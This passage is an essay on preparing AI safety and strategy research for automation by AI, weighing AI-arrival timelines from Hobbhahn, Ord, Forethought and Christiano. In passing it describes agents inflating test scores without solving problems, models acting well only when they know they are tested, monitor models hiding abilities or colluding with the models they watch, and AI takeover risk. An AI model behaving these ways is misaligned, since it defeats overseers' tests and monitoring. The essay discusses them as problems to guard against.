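Since 2014, it has also become possible to increase the labour available later by preparing work for AI systems to do. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, from April 2025, Marius Hobbhahn argued that this preparation was already urgent. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, expects AI to make nearly all of it obsolete once AI matches the best human safety researchers. He still wants a head start of at least a few months, so that each generation of AI can immediately help make the next one safer.

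Hobbhahn distinguishes two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI carries it out. For example, researchers already have language models write attacks on other models to find their weaknesses. They could give the attacking models more expert knowledge, then run thousands of them continuously, and eventually let them invent new kinds of attack. In research automation, the AI develops and tests its own ideas. He expected this to begin with well-defined projects of 30 minutes and then four hours, followed by less precisely defined projects of eight hours or more, and finally projects lasting months.

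In 2025 Hobbhahn thought people could already automate many pipelines, but he was much more doubtful about automating research. A year later, Anthropic's agents beat human-tuned methods of weak-to-strong supervision, and by August 2026 agents were choosing and testing their own remedies for alignment failures for up to 48 hours. That is far longer than eight hours, but people had defined the problems and built the tests. In his stages, Hobbhahn assumes that AI will get better at longer projects and vaguer ones together, but so far it has improved much faster at long projects than at vague ones.

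#### Tests and well-defined questions

Hobbhahn wanted researchers to prepare good measures of progress and many well-defined projects. In the August experiment, the agents did not measurably benefit from the remedies human researchers proposed, but they could not have made progress without the tests. It therefore seems better to write down a precise question and a way to recognise a good answer than to suggest the answer.

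The tests must also withstand agents that try to raise their score without solving the problem. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post proposed treating a test like published software, with numbered versions and a public record of every change. The test's developers would keep some questions private and pay people who find ways to inflate the score.

The order of preparation matters too. Hobbhahn pointed out that a model might behave well because it knows it is being tested, so researchers should learn to detect this before they rely on behavioural tests. This problem soon arose with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

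He would like safety teams to have procedures ready to use on a new model the day it appears. For instance, before using the model to monitor other models, they would check whether it was hiding its abilities and whether it would collude with the models it was monitoring. This preparation has become more valuable since Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may help improve the next one. If the safety team needs ten days to set up its experiments, it has only four left to run them. Another commenter, who was trying to start an organisation for this work, thought the necessary software could take more than two years to build.

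Large donors may one day want to buy a great deal of AI labour at short notice. Hobbhahn suggests asking which safety method would reliably produce more safety if somebody spent $1 billion of computing power on it. A donor could look for one with a trial costing about $2.5 million, with $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments and $400,000 for a series of runs, each costing twice as much as the last. If the results improved predictably with spending, the donor would pay for larger runs. If not, the organisation running the trial would close or try again.

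#### Questions without a score

Questions of strategy or philosophy are harder to prepare for AI because they have no answer key. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes creating evaluations and benchmarks for large-scale strategic questions and collecting human-produced data. The researcher could write 50 questions about space law, list what a good answer to each must address, and pay several lawyers to mark AI answers and explain their marks. Her own early essays on the subject, including the failed drafts, might be useful examples.

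This gives her a reason to do some of the work she means to leave to AI. A commenter on *Which questions can't we punt?* compared it to hiring, which is easier when the employer knows how to do the job well. The same commenter wondered whether Forethought should skip strategy research and put all its effort into a good handover to later AI, but added that doing a lot of the research might be the best way to produce training data. An organisation that wanted to produce training data would choose typical questions that experts can mark consistently over the most important question it could find, and it would record its reasoning as well as its conclusions.

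An abstract in *Our research*, Forethought's list of its papers, also recommends securing computing power for important tools and making them easier to adopt. According to the abstract, general progress in AI limits how much anyone can speed up a particular tool, but even a small gain could be decisive. If a treaty conference takes place in month 28, an AI adviser that is ready in month 27 is far more useful than one ready in month 30.

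The delegates must also be willing to listen to AI advice. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author warn against assuming that people will quickly defer to AI on strategy, and expect coalitions that form early to keep their influence for some time. A ministry could start now by asking AI for forecasts on minor decisions and recording how often they were right. After two years it would know which kinds of advice to trust. A minister who first consults AI during a crisis has no such record, and may ignore good advice or follow bad advice. Hobbhahn adds that organisations take months or years to change their habits, and that a safety team may need its company's agreement long before it asks for scarce computing power.

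Some readers of Hobbhahn's post worried that this kind of preparation could backfire. If people automate experimental safety research but not its theoretical foundations, they may start a cycle of AI self-improvement without a theory that would still hold for superintelligence. Another reader had kept a similar proposal private because others could use the same tools to make AI more capable. Tests for a specific safety problem carry less of this risk than a general-purpose automated researcher.

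### Clear concepts and quick first answers

Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author give high priority to clarifying basic concepts, even though this rarely tells anyone what to do next. They ask, for example, which AI systems people should think of as tools and which as more like individuals, and how to think about a group of several AI systems and some people acting as one system. Anyone writing rules on liability, voting or welfare will have to assume answers to these questions. They also ask whether AI takeover, misuse and coups are the main dangers or just the easiest to describe. If they are just the easiest to describe, precautions designed for them might fail when events turn out slightly differently.

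The commenter who made the comparison with hiring was sceptical of this because such work is slow and hard to evaluate. The objection is serious, since somebody can spend years refining a distinction that nobody needs. But the same difficulties mean that AI may take longer to learn this work, which is one reason the essay recommends doing it early. A reasonable compromise would be to work on a concept when people are about to make a decision that depends on it.

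For questions left for later, *Which questions can't we punt?* often recommends a quick first answer, partly because the decision to postpone may be wrong. Suppose a small institute has postponed 20 questions, and each has a 10% chance of needing an answer before AI can help. On average two will, but nobody knows which. One researcher could spend two weeks on each question in 40 weeks, and the institute would then have some work to draw on for whichever questions came up. Under logarithmic returns, going from one week of work on a question to ten is worth as much as going from ten to a hundred, so the first few weeks are especially valuable.

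By Ord's arithmetic, two weeks is often too little. A question that would otherwise deserve ten researcher-years should still get one, even with a 90% chance of ample AI help.

Quick answers can also do harm if people take them as final. In his July interview, Ord complains that many people think for less than a day about how to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China, then conclude that verification is impossible. During the Cold War, the two superpowers needed to prove to each other that they had scrapped bombers. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people find ideas like this only after working on a problem for a long time. A two-week study of a deferred question should therefore concentrate on when the question will arise, who will need the answer and which choices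 would be hard to reverse. It can include a best guess, but should make clear how little work went into it.

Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and their co-author also suggest imagining that an intelligence explosion began a year ago and has gone badly wrong, then asking what we would wish we had understood earlier. For the rules on settling space, we might wish we had understood that somebody could launch a probe while others were still debating how to divide up the stars.

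### Dividing effort when nobody knows the date

How much of this preparation makes sense depends on how long people have. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had a wide range at the time: a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% later still. Anyone who planned only for the most likely term would probably be planning for the wrong one.

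Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and he gives about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, roughly how long a new book takes to have an effect. A new book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He once thought it was too late to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI comes first.

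He also expects the world to be very different if AI comes late. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment could make slowing AI down a popular policy. People preparing for that case should rely less on the technology and politicians of 2026, and should avoid predictions that would discredit them if nothing dramatic happens by then.

#### Christiano's warning

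In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human feedback, gave a much more urgent view in a series of lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless companies slow down. In the same week, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, published an update predicting in its title that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all.

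The following table shows how much of its value a project keeps if it is worthless once transformative AI arrives. The first column of percentages uses Ord's estimates. The second assumes a one in three chance of arrival every year, although Christiano gave that figure for only one year and hopes governments will slow development. The last gives each view equal weight.

| Years until the project pays off | Ord's estimates | One in three every year | Equal weight on both |
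|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 80% | 13% | 47% |
| 12 | 50% | 1% | 25% |

A five-year project has to be 1.25 times as good as one that has its effect immediately to be worth choosing on Ord's estimates, and nearly eight times as good on the pessimistic ones. For someone who can't decide between the two sets of estimates, the threshold is a little more than twice as good. Ord thinks some long projects achieve 10 or even 100 times as much as the alternatives, and a tenfold advantage would be enough in all three cases. His examples include Giving What We Can, the charity-pledge organisation he helped found in 2009, which more than 10,000 people have joined. But most new organisations do much less well, and founders can't know in advance how well theirs will do.

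Despite his warning, Christiano would leave some of the work to AI. He doubts that any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion. He told his audience that companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now", until they can protect their models and research from theft, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Without that security, a company that wanted to pause and let its AI work on alignment might lose its models to a less careful rival.

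#### Where effort counts most

A person can also sometimes do more by planning for a less likely date. Forethought compared 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates for the full automation of AI research, leaving aside how likely each was. For work to prevent an AI takeover, it favoured planning for a date two to ten years away. For work such as preventing coups or helping people reason better, which would improve a future without an AI takeover, it tentatively favoured dates more than ten years away.

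The reason for the second recommendation is that better institutions are of little use if AI takes over anyway. If the chance of avoiding a takeover is 50% with an early date and 80% with a late one, the same improvement is worth 1.6 times as much in the late case. Forethought was unsure whether people could achieve as much in the late case, because safety researchers now have influence through their close ties to the leading companies and could lose it if governments or Chinese companies take the lead.

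What is worth doing now to prevent a takeover depends on how much someone can do at short notice. Suppose an experienced alignment researcher could reduce the risk three times as much if the date is 2027 as if it is 2035. By Forethought's estimates, a future without a takeover is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much if the date is 2035, so her work is worth about twice as much if it is 2027. She should plan for 2027 unless she thinks it is less than about half as likely as 2035. A foundation that could achieve only half as much by 2027, because it can't find enough good projects in time, should plan for 2027 only if it thinks that date is nearly three times as likely as 2035.

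These comparisons are about where to put most of one's effort, and the answer need not be the same for everyone. Ord thinks the community as a whole should prepare for every plausible date, while each person specialises. A town near a volcano needs an evacuation plan in case it erupts this year and earthworks to divert the lava in case it erupts in ten years, but different people can work on each. In March, Ord thought governments were doing too little about an early date, and that people already working on AI safety might be betting on one too heavily. After the warnings of November, that second judgment is harder to defend when applied to people who can act at once, though it could still be right about the students and officials they advise.

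In Forethought's examples, detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon. Recruiting school pupils, building up safety research in China and supporting candidates for junior political office all need more time. A state legislator, for example, may take ten years to reach a position of national influence. The examples also show that a person's current position matters, since a senior official can order a security review this month, while a junior one may do more by earning promotion.

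A first-year student can hardly affect what happens in the next three years, whatever she studies. Even if she thinks there is a 70% chance that transformative AI will arrive before she graduates, her choice of degree will matter almost entirely in the other 30% of cases, so she should choose it mainly with a later arrival in mind. A security engineer at an AI company with the same forecast should prepare for an early arrival, because he can start protecting the company's models tomorrow.
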